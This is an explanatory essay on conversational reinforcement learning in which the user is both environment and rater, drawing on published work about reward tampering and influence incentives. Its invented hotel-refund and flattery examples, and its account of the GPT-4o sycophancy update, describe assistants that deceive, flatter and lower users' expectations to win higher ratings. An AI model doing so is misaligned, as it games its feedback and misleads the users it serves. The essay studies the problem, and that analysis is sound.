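# The user as both environment and evaluator in conversational reinforcement learning

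## What does it mean for the user to be both environment and evaluator?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Developers of chatbots and other dialogue systems use it to tune how a language model replies to people. Sometimes the score comes from the user in the conversation. She is then both part of the environment, because the system's messages affect her, and the evaluator who grades the result. A grade she gives at the end of a conversation can therefore reward the system for changing her as well as for helping her.

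In an invented example, a hotel booking site charges a traveller's card even though her booking failed, and she explains this to the site's chat assistant. Over five turns, the assistant asks for her reference number, warns her that refunds can take three weeks although ten days is normal, sympathises at length, wrongly blames her bank, and finally confirms a refund within ten days. She rates the conversation five out of five. Another traveller with the same problem talks to an assistant that mentions the ten days at once, admits the site's mistake and files the same refund. He gets his money back just as quickly but gives a three, so the less honest assistant receives the higher score.

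### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training conversational agents, writes a conversation as an alternating sequence $x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots$, where each $x$ is a message from the user and each $a$ is a message from the agent. The **state** at turn $t$ is the conversation through the user's latest message, $s_t = (x_1, a_1, \dots, x_t)$. The **action** is the agent's next message. The **policy** is the rule, here a language model, that chooses the action based on the state. The **environment** is whatever produces the next $x$, which in a chat is mostly the user.

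A **reward** is a number received after an action. The **return** is the total reward for a whole conversation, and the **horizon** is the number of turns over which it is summed. With horizon $H$, the return is $G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H$, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return. For the traveller, $H = 5$, the first four rewards are zero and the fifth is her score of 5, so $G = 5$. *Iterative Policy Optimization* includes a similar version of the problem, in which the reward is zero except when an outcome arrives.

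In conversational reinforcement learning, "state" refers to the text of the conversation. This is different from the rater's state, which is her mood, expectations, beliefs and preferences when she gives the rating. The policy has no direct access to the rater's state and can respond only to signs of it in what she writes.

During training, the policy holds many conversations, an update makes the messages from high-return conversations more probable, and the updated policy repeats the process. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the current policy holds several complete conversations for each task, and the method compares each one with the others in its group. The user's sentences serve as context, but the update changes only the probabilities of the agent's words. Suppose four conversations about the failed booking have returns of 5, 3, 3 and 1. The average is 3, so the update makes the messages in the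 first conversation more probable and those in the last less probable.

According to *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), training usually gives one reward for the whole conversation, so a well-chosen question, an error and the later repair of that error all receive the same credit. The warning about three weeks therefore also receives credit from the traveller's rating of five.

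It matters that the policy learns from its own conversations. The user's later messages and final score follow what the policy wrote, so its training data includes its effects on people. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) instead trains on a fixed collection of real users' conversations, though it predicts major gains from having a deployed model keep learning from its own.

### Reward models

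People are too slow and too expensive to score every message a policy generates in training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Paid raters choose the better of two candidate responses. The reward model learns to predict those choices by giving each response a number, which serves as the reward. If response A scores $\Delta$ higher than response B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores 2 higher.

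A reward model trained this way also reproduces its raters' oversights. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, since few of them checked, even though they had been told that "lying isn't helpful". They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on the better response only about 63% of the time. So human feedback can be gamed even in the ordinary set-up, where users don't grade their own conversations.

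### Who is acted on, and who scores

In the simplest arrangement, a third-party rater scores one response in a conversation where she was never the user. Someone else wrote the prompt, and that person neither reads the candidate responses nor grades them. Only the response she is reading can influence the rater, because no earlier turn of the conversation has influenced her. Even so, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training on such after-the-fact comparisons can favour flattery, an air of authority or the hiding of information.

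The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study were in a different position because they held the conversations themselves. A worker wrote a message, saw two possible replies, chose the better one and continued from there, making about four comparisons per conversation. At each turn, the same person was affected by the assistant's replies and scored them. She was still not a real customer, though, so if the assistant falsely told her that a hotel room was booked, she would never go to the hotel and find out.

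When the traveller rates the conversation at its end, she is both the environment the messages act on and the only evaluator. She gives one score after the last turn, and it covers all five turns, including the ones that influenced how she chose it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the policy normally has no information about an individual annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that work on raters on average. A rater who converses with the policy reveals things about herself, and the policy can tailor its messages to them. This applies to crowdworkers as well as to users, and the paper names Anthropic's set-up as the main exception to its view that paid annotation is relatively safe.

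Large deployed chatbots, as far as their makers have described them, fall between these cases, because the user scores single messages rather than the whole conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta on the heart emojis that users attach to single responses, with up to ten turns of earlier conversation as context. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one of several reward signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained models to predict whether a user of its chatbot would continue or give a thumbs-up, but used the predictions only to select training examples, and described how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question. One score for a whole conversation is a simpler case than most of this practice, but it is the right place to begin because the problem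 is easiest to see there.

In much current research, a simulator, now usually a language model, plays the user and often supplies the rating too. *MIMESIS* freezes its simulator and trains the agent against it, while Zhao and colleagues treat each simulated reply both as context for the next message and as noisy evidence of how well the preceding ones went. The simulator is then both environment and evaluator, but the agent is learning to influence a program's imitation of a person, so the results apply to people only to the extent that the imitation is faithful.

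### The argument in plain words

Training makes a message more probable when a high rating follows it. The rating depends partly on the help and partly on the rater's state, which earlier messages can change. So training will tend to favour messages that change raters in ways that raise the ratings they give, whether or not the help improves. This can happen even if the program doesn't want good ratings or understand what a rating is, because selection among conversations is enough to produce the effect.

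Versions of this worry predate today's chatbots. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward function. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) extends the worry to language, which is well suited to swaying human judgement, and suggests that someone other than the user might do the evaluating. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) notes that an agent optimised for total user satisfaction may push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

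Feedback gaming, which overlaps with tampering, means getting positive feedback by exploiting flaws in how people rate, without serving them better. An assistant that sounds confident because raters reward confidence is gaming the feedback, though it may not change the rater at all. If it first lowers her expectations so that she rates it higher, it is tampering, because it changes the person who produces the score.

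Williams and colleagues claim that maximising a reward signal inherently creates an incentive to influence its source by any means possible. This goes further than the basic argument supports. If users' moods and expectations hardly change in five turns, or hardly affect the score, a system gains little by influencing them, so the size of the problem is an empirical question. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system will often have an incentive to change people if it can influence them easily, but will often have none if it has little power over them.

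### Mood, expectations and beliefs

The traveller brought three separate things to her rating, and they behave differently.

The sympathy on turn three improved her mood. A good mood can raise a score even when it has nothing to do with the service, and it fades by itself. Han and colleagues noticed that Meta's users often leave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. This is consistent with mood raising scores but does not establish it, since good help may also lead to a warm ending.

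She judged the answer against her expectations. Ten days would disappoint someone who hoped for two but relieve someone who feared twenty-one. Influence on her score through her expectations is hard to detect afterwards, because she had only one conversation and doesn't know what score she would otherwise have given.

She thought the bank was at fault for what had happened. A rating based on a false belief can be sincere and even reasonable, given what the user was told. Williams and colleagues built one of their training environments around a failed booking in which the simulated user cannot see the error. A user may learn the truth later, at the hotel desk, but by then she has already given the rating.

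Expectations are arguably a kind of belief, but they deserve separate treatment because an assistant can lower them without saying anything false, by choosing which true things to mention. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a broader category, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her evaluation, including her preferences. A short exchange about a refund probably changes those preferences little, but an assistant that someone talks to for a year might change them a good deal.

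### Why influence as such is not the fault

A good assistant also changes the user. Telling the traveller that she is entitled to a refund changes her beliefs. An apology for a real mistake may improve her mood, and it should. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that changing the person may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly reject the person's initial state as a baseline for harm, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them, as when a news service keeps a reader informed.

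The rating rewards both kinds of change equally. The model gets the same reward for a five whether it actually comforted the user or lowered their expectations.

Asking the user does not always settle which influence is welcome and which is objectionable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her AI assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it earns more reward by soothing her worries about health than by holding her to her plan, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The earlier Alice might have found this horrifying, so it is unclear which Alice should do the rating. The same paper shows that changing the story attached to a formal example, without changing its mathematics, can turn objectionable influence into welcome influence. A criterion for bad influence therefore has to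 come from somewhere other than the reward numbers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also consider whether the person knows that something is trying to change her and whether she ends up worse off.

### Incentive, intention and behaviour

A training set-up creates an incentive for a behaviour, roughly, when that behaviour would raise the reward the system receives in training. An influence incentive is a stricter notion, which requires that every reward-maximising policy changes the rater's state compared with a policy that does nothing. A system trained under either kind of incentive can still behave well. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a system may never act on its incentives because of limited data, too little training, low capacity or convergence on a decent but suboptimal strategy.

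Intention concerns how the system produces its messages. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intention to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about minds or moral status. One test they discuss is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If the three-week warning disappeared for a traveller who mentions that she processes refunds for a living, that would be some evidence of planning, though a habit learned from many similar conversations could look the same. A model's written reasoning does not settle the matter either. Williams and colleagues found passages in which their trained models justified manipulating a user as being for the user's own good, but they declined to draw firm conclusions because such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its output.

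The behaviour in the transcripts can appear without an incentive. A language model may produce manipulative sentences because its original training text contained many of them. To show that the rating caused a behaviour, one has to compare the model before and after training on that rating, with other things held fixed.

In real episodes, the effect of user feedback can rarely be isolated. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which likely amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The behaviour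 is not in dispute, and it is plausible that the feedback signal encouraged it. But the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

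## How is the argument stated formally?

The formal argument is easiest to follow in a conversation of two turns, with invented numbers. On the first turn, the assistant can either work on the user's problem or flatter her. Work adds 1.0 to the quality of the help and leaves her mood at 0. Flattery uses up space that could have gone to the problem, so it adds only 0.4 to quality, but it raises her mood by 1.0. The second turn is the same either way, and then she rates the conversation. Her rating is

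$$r = q + \lambda m,$$

where $q$ is quality, $m$ is mood and $\lambda$ is the weight of mood in her score.

| First turn | Quality | Mood | Score for quality alone | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flatter | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | $0.4 + \lambda$ |

A third-party rater who scores quality alone scores work 0.6 higher than flattery. The user scores flattery higher than work once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6. For example, flattery gets 1.2 from the user when $\lambda$ is 0.8 and 0.9 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, while work gets 1.0 in both cases.

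A policy that flatters with probability $p$ has an average return of $1.0 + p(\lambda - 0.6)$. Because this is linear in $p$, the best policy never flatters when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and always flatters when it is above. Real training rarely reaches the best policy, so one would expect a drift rather than a sudden switch, with the direction of the drift changing at $\lambda = 0.6$.

Users also differ in how much mood affects their scores. Suppose it has no effect for half of them ($\lambda = 0$) and a large effect for the other half ($\lambda = 1$). A policy that can't distinguish the two groups does best by working for everyone, because flattering everyone earns only 0.9 on average. If it can distinguish them, it earns 1.2 by working for the first group and flattering the second. A policy can therefore still benefit from flattering the users it works on, even when the average $\lambda$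 is below the threshold.

Informal versions of this trade-off go back at least to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which later papers cite for slightly different claims. A 2024 paper on changing reward functions, by Carroll and colleagues including Russell, cites it for the claim that systems optimised for people's future preferences will influence those people to be easier to satisfy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) cites it for recommender systems that make users' preferences more predictable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* cites it for the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotional state to collect more "likes", which is the closest of the three to the flattery example.

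### The example as a causal graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance variables and rewards. By convention, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

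The two-turn example needs four nodes. A square $A$ stands for the choice between work and flattery, two circles stand for quality $Q$ and mood $M$, and a diamond $R$ stands for the rating. Arrows run from $A$ to both circles and from both circles to $R$, which gives two routes from the choice to the rating, $A \to Q \to R$ and $A \to M \to R$.

In a longer conversation, dotted arrows would run from the transcript into each later decision, but none would run from the user's mood, because the policy cannot observe it. This gives the user little protection, since the policy can still learn during training which messages earn high ratings on average.

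The graph only shows what can affect what. Calculating a return also requires a function for each node, such as $r = q + \lambda m$, and probabilities for the chance events.

Farquhar and colleagues restate a definition by Everitt and others of an **instrumental control incentive**, which makes precise the idea that an agent could use a variable as a means to reward. To test for one over mood:

1. Find the best policy and its expected return.
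2. Replace the user's mood with the mood she would have had under some other action $a$, and leave the agent's actual choice in place.
3. Recalculate the return. If it differs for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over mood.

In symbols, write $V(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, given what the agent observes before it acts, and $V_a(\pi)$ for the same quantity after the replacement in step 2. The incentive exists if

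$$V_a(\pi^*) \neq V(\pi^*)$$

for every optimal policy $\pi^*$.

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the best policy flatters and earns 1.2. If the user instead had the mood that work would have left her in, the same conversation would earn 0.4, so the incentive exists. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best policy does the work and earns 1.0. If she had the mood that flattery would have produced, that conversation would earn 1.5, so the incentive still exists, even though the best policy never flatters. The test detects whether controlling mood would be worthwhile if doing so had no other effect on reward. In the example, flattery lowers quality by 0.6, which outweighs the 0.5 gained from better mood at $\lambda = 0.5$.

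A graph with a single decision can be checked more quickly, because **it admits an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward.** The path $A \to M \to R$ meets this condition. The incentive disappears if the assistant cannot affect mood (no $A \to M$) or if mood cannot affect the rating (no $M \to R$). The condition also holds when mood affects the reward indirectly, for example if a cheerful user writes warmer messages and the reward depends on those messages.

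Here, "admits" means that some set of functions consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states that a causal diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence, since a variable may ignore something that has an arrow into it. A diagram can therefore show that a training set-up leaves room for the problem, but not how large the problem is, because the diagram is the same for $\lambda = 0.01$, which would hardly affect the score, and $\lambda = 5$, which would dominate it.

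The diagram also doesn't distinguish good routes from bad ones. The path through quality, which the designers want the assistant to use, meets the same condition.

The path criterion covers only one decision, which is enough for the two-turn example because the agent has nothing left to choose on the second turn. For longer interactions, Farquhar and colleagues consider one action at a time and fix the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, so each problem again has a single decision.

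Fixing the example with a reward that penalizes putting the user in the wrong mood would require someone to specify the right mood. Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment **delicate** if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. They give people's preferences and political beliefs as examples. There may be no defensible ranking of a person's possible beliefs, or the designers may be unable to write one down accurately. Their proposal, one of several possible remedies, is to train the agent on only those effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

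### A reward function that the agent can change

So far, mood has been one more ingredient of the score. The reward tampering paper separates the thing under evaluation from the function that evaluates it. At time $t$ the agent receives

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ contains the settings of the reward function at that moment. The model also has a fixed set of intended settings, $\Theta_*$, which gives the reward the designers wanted the agent to receive, $R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. The settings change over time with probability

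$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The agent's action $A_t$ appears in that expression, so the agent can affect the function that will score it later. The agent can gain reward through the state of the world ($A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$) or through the settings ($A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$). Users benefit from the first path but rarely from the second.

The two-turn example fits this form. Let $S$ be the quality of the help, let $\Theta$ be the user's mood, and let $R(S; \Theta) = S + \lambda\Theta$, with the intended setting at $\Theta_* = 0$. The intended reward is 1.0 for work and 0.4 for flattery, but the agent receives $0.4 + \lambda$ for flattery.

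The paper illustrates the problem with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function starts with the signs reversed. If the agent visits a square that represents the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other squares that flip the signs directly. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both signs to positive and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. Each rock adds one to the received reward and subtracts one from the intended reward.

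The paper's formal claim is only that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The paper makes an exception for a function that already gives every state the maximum reward, because the agent would gain nothing by tampering. The conversational equivalent would be a user who always gives five stars.

Such tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. A user who rates her own conversation meets this condition because she is both the environment that receives the agent's messages and the evaluator who produces the score.

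The paper also distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the information it receives. In the hotel example, sympathy that made the traveller a more generous judge would change the function. The false claim about her bank is closer to changing the information, because it doesn't change her standards but gives her the wrong facts to apply them to. The distinction is easier to draw for a computer program than for a person, whose beliefs and standards may change together.

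An ordinary **Markov decision process** (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, contains states, actions, probabilities for how actions change the state, and one reward function. These alone don't determine what counts as tampering. Somebody has to decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which influences on it are improper. In the grid, the designers decided this when they labelled the squares. In a conversation, they would have to decide which changes to a user's mood or expectations count as tampering and which are ordinary good service.

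### When a person's judgement changes

That model depends heavily on the settings $\Theta_*$, which provide a correct answer against which to measure the received reward. For a refund, the judgement she would have given without the flattery is a reasonable candidate for that answer. A correct answer is much harder to find for a person whose preferences change over months.

Carroll and colleagues leave the correct answer out. Their **dynamic-reward MDP** (DR-MDP) consists of five things:

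- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, for the world outside the person;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible states of the person;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$;
- transition probabilities $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which describe how an action changes both the world and the person;
- a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, one for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$.

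Here $\theta$ is the rater's state. The same event can have a different value under each $\theta$. For example, a user may find a chatbot's long message of sympathy comforting in one state and tiresome in another.

Roughly, $R_\theta$ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to a person in state $\theta$. It is not meant to be a deep truth about her. Such methods mix preferences with passing moods, mistaken beliefs and biases. Carroll and colleagues agree that describing a change of belief as a change of reward function can be odd, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate preferences from these other influences in practice.

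A DR-MDP doesn't specify what the system should maximise, because it doesn't specify which reward function should evaluate which turn. Two natural choices matter most here. **Real-time reward** evaluates each turn from the person's state at that turn:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

**Final reward** evaluates every turn from her state at the end:

$$U_{\mathrm{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

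The formulas differ only in the subscript on $\theta$. A third option, initial reward, evaluates every turn from her state at the start.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is about Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in an "influenced" state, or do nothing, which returns him to his "natural" state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and wants the system never to show them, even if he were to become a believer. In his influenced state, he scores it at +100 and wants the system always to show them.

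The comparison also needs values for doing nothing. The paper describes a second example, about a personal trainer, as mathematically identical. In that example, doing nothing is worth 10 to the person in her original state and −100 in her changed state. With those values and Bob starting in his natural state, the totals are as follows.

| Horizon | Real-time: do nothing | Real-time: always influence | Final: do nothing | Final: always influence |
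|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, natural Bob gives the first exposure −100. By the second step he has changed, so each later exposure earns +100. Over two steps these rewards cancel out, and doing nothing is still better. Over three or more steps, influencing Bob is better. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, influence is always optimal when the horizon is long enough.

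Final reward removes the initial penalty because it doesn't count natural Bob's objection. The first exposure changes Bob, and the changed Bob then evaluates that same exposure at +100. Influence therefore scores higher even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche for influence incentives".

A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the numbers are right, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best outcome because he gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare is a sum over moments, and that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth the same as 100 points from natural Bob.

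Natural Bob could make doing nothing the better choice over ten steps by scoring the first exposure below −800. But if he can adjust his score to get the outcome he wants, influenced Bob can raise his own scores in response, and this escalation has no natural end. Carroll and colleagues compare it to strategic voting. I think this argument is a good reply to anyone who expects better numbers alone to solve the problem, although it doesn't show that all comparisons between a person's earlier and later states are meaningless.

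### Which objective matches an end-of-conversation rating?

Carroll and colleagues consider a set-up in which a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to an entire conversation after it ends. They conclude that, for conversations of equal length, training on such labels would be similar to maximising final reward. The user judges every turn, including the first, as the person she is at the end of the conversation. If she instead scored each message as it arrived, and training added up the scores, the result would resemble real-time reward.

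Final reward is a sum over turns, while an end-of-conversation rating is one number. This mismatch matters little, because any objective for a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, can be written as a single reward given at the end, with zero reward before that. The state must then include the full history, so that the reward can depend on everything that happened. The more substantial mismatch is psychological. Final reward assumes that the user reviews every turn from her final point of view and adds up the results, and real users may do something much cruder.

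The correspondence also depends on three simplifying assumptions:

- What the system observes is enough to identify the rater's state.
- People in the same state respond to messages in the same way.
- Training covers the range of people and situations that the system will later meet.

The first assumption is doubtful for a short chat with a stranger. When the assumptions fail, the learned reward becomes a mixture of judgements from different people in different states. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to produce influence incentives too, because it is unlikely to balance those judgements correctly by accident. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

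### A second definition of incentive

Carroll and colleagues also state the influence incentive formally. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$ be the policy that always does nothing, and let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of states that the person passes through. A policy $\pi$ influences her if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}}).$$

An influence incentive exists only if every optimal policy does this, so a tie with a policy that doesn't rules it out. In the two-turn example, suppose that doing nothing would leave the user's mood at 0. At $\lambda = 0.6$, work and flattery earn the same reward, so one optimal policy leaves her mood at 0 and the incentive doesn't exist. Above 0.6, every optimal policy flatters, so the incentive exists.

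The influence incentive and the instrumental control incentive can come apart in both directions:

| Case | Instrumental control incentive | Influence incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery example, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Yes | No |
| Flattery example, $\lambda = 0.8$ | Yes | Yes |
| Reward only for acting randomly | No | Possible |

The last row is an example from Carroll and colleagues. A system rewarded only for behaving randomly gains nothing by changing people, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them. Its random behaviour may still change them, and if every optimal policy changes them, the influence incentive exists. Carroll and colleagues chose this wider definition because accidental side effects can also do harm.

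I find the influence incentive more useful for predicting behaviour and the control incentive more useful for diagnosis. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the control incentive is a warning that flattery would become worthwhile if it reduced quality less. If a new model could flatter without loss of quality, the best policy would change immediately, even though users hadn't changed.

The weak point of the influence definition is its baseline, a policy that does nothing. A chat assistant that never replied would still affect the traveller's mood. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define in practice. In an example about clickbait, they use ordinary news as the baseline and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For an assistant, a plain and accurate answer might be a sensible baseline, but the measured influence would then depend on who decides what counts as plain.

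### Whose judgement should count?

A policy is optimal with respect to a particular $\theta$ if it maximises the total reward when $R_\theta$ evaluates every turn. A DR-MDP is **normatively ambiguous** if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob's best policy is always to do nothing, influenced Bob's is always to influence, and no policy does both.

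In the flattery example, the user prefers work to flattery by 0.6 in both moods. If she judged both options in a neutral mood, she would score work at 1.0 and flattery at 0.4. If she judged both in a good mood, she would score them at $1.0 + \lambda$ and $0.4 + \lambda$. But she scores only the conversation she had, in the mood it left her in, so a policy trained on her ratings will flatter her when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6.

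Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case for real-time reward. A person in her original state scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. She scores doing nothing higher in both states. Over two steps, however, doing nothing twice yields 10, while influence followed by doing nothing yields $0 + 25 = 25$. The gain comes entirely from moving her into a state where she scores everything higher.

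A good mood may be valuable to the flattered user in itself, and the quality score would leave that value out. But $\lambda$ measures how much her mood changes her rating, which needn't equal how much she values the mood. A cheerful customer might add a full point to a score without being willing to give up any help to feel cheerful.

The problem could be treated as a normal MDP, without a new formalism. The rater's state $\theta_t$ would become part of the ordinary state, $\dot{s}_t = (s_t, \theta_t)$, and a single reward function would take it into account. Standard methods would then apply.

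Putting $\theta$ into the state works mathematically, but it doesn't determine which reward to use. When the system shows natural Bob his first conspiracy theory, the expanded state changes from "natural" to "influenced". The reward for that step could be −100, if Bob as he was before the step evaluates it, or +100, if Bob as he is afterwards does. With one step to go, doing nothing is optimal under the first choice and influence is optimal under the second. Using the state before the step gives real-time reward, which is a possible choice, but expanding the state doesn't justify it.

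Carroll and colleagues prove the general version of this point. For any way of scoring whole trajectories, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Because the conversion works for every scoring method, it can't help anyone choose between them.

Another solution would be to find the person's true reward function, which would settle every disagreement between her earlier and later judgements. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it exists, and argue that it could not be found even if it did. Finding it would require either a learning method that corrects for every bias in her feedback, or feedback given from an ideal state of mind that no real person has.

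The numbers in the model also can't determine whether influence is welcome or objectionable, since the same mathematics can fit both. In the personal trainer example, an AI system can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but approves of it once she has energy. Many people would side with energetic Diana and against influenced Bob. If both intuitions are correct, and a system may face either case, any rule that looks only at the mathematical structure will get one of them wrong.

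The obvious objection is that the model must have left out whatever makes the two cases different, and that a complete description would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this incompleteness, but they reply that in practice nobody will manage to collect everything morally relevant about a situation and express it as rewards. A developer who trains on end-of-conversation ratings has still, in effect, chosen the rule of judging by the user's final state.

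## Does it matter whether the reward depends on the transcript or on the rater's state?

When a model is trained on end-of-conversation ratings, the user rates each conversation in the state it left her in. This is a **state-dependent reward**. It has the form $R(\tau, \theta)$, where $\tau$ is the transcript, meaning everything that both sides wrote, and $\theta$ is the rater's state when she gives her score, so the same transcript can earn different scores. An alternative is a **transcript-based reward** $R(\tau)$, which gives a transcript the same score whoever reads it and whatever their mood.

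*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) formally models the state-dependent case. In the model, a person's internal state at each step of an interaction affects her feedback, so the feedback can differ from the reward that encodes the task.

### A test

A simple test separates the two forms. Would a stranger, or the same user a week later, give the same transcript the same score?

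In the flattery example with $\lambda = 0.8$, the user rates flattery 1.2 and work 1.0, while a stranger who reads both in a neutral mood rates them 0.4 and 1.0. The user would agree with the stranger a week later, once her good mood had faded.

A single disagreement between the user and the stranger is weak evidence that the reward depends on the rater's state, because people also differ in taste and attention. A gap that varies with the kind of conversation is better evidence. In this example, the user scores flattering conversations 0.8 higher than the stranger does, but scores work conversations the same. If the stranger scored everything 0.3 lower, the gaps would be 1.1 and 0.3, which still differ by 0.8.

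It helps to ask both people. The stranger didn't share the user's mood or expectations, but he doesn't know how badly she needed the money. The user knows that, but within a week she may have learned whether the refund arrived, and that could change her score for a reason unrelated to mood.

### Which path does a transcript-based reward cut?

In the causal graph of the flattery example, the assistant's choice $A$ affects the rating $R$ through the quality of the help and through the user's mood $M$. With a transcript-based reward, the only arrow into $R$ comes from the transcript $\tau$, so the arrow $M \to R$ disappears. The assistant can no longer get a higher rating simply because the user feels generous when she picks a number.

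But the transcript includes the user's own messages, and the assistant helped to cause those. If $X$ is her next message, mood can still affect the reward along the path

$$A \to M \to X \to \tau \to R.$$

Suppose the reward is the quality of the help plus 0.4 for every "thank you", and flattery produces two extra thank-yous. If the help is worth 0.4, the flattering conversation earns $0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2$, the same as it did from the user's rating. A stranger who counted the thank-yous would get the same total, so a reward can pass the test and still favor flattery. The thank-yous needn't even reflect a better mood, since people often thank a chatbot out of politeness.

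According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, if every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. The user's mood would meet this condition if the reward depended only on the assistant's messages. But nobody can judge whether an answer helped without reading the question, and once the reward depends on the question, the assistant can gain by steering the user towards questions that are easier to answer.

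### Rewards taken from the user's replies

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on rewards of this kind. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. From these conversations they computed rewards for positive sentiment in the user's messages, shifts from negative to positive sentiment, the number of words the user typed, conversation length and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to the user's message.

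The researchers designed the chatbot to prompt these reactions, wanting it to be "intrinsically motivated to produce positive reactions in its human conversation partner". Their practical reason was that users rarely pressed the buttons for voting on replies.

The chatbots trained on these rewards all came to use more cheerful and supportive language. In one sample conversation, a user asks what's up, the chatbot replies that it is glad to see her and happy that she isn't alone, and she thanks it for being nice. One of the versions trained without a penalty for drifting from ordinary language asked a question on every turn and made every reply as long as the system allowed.

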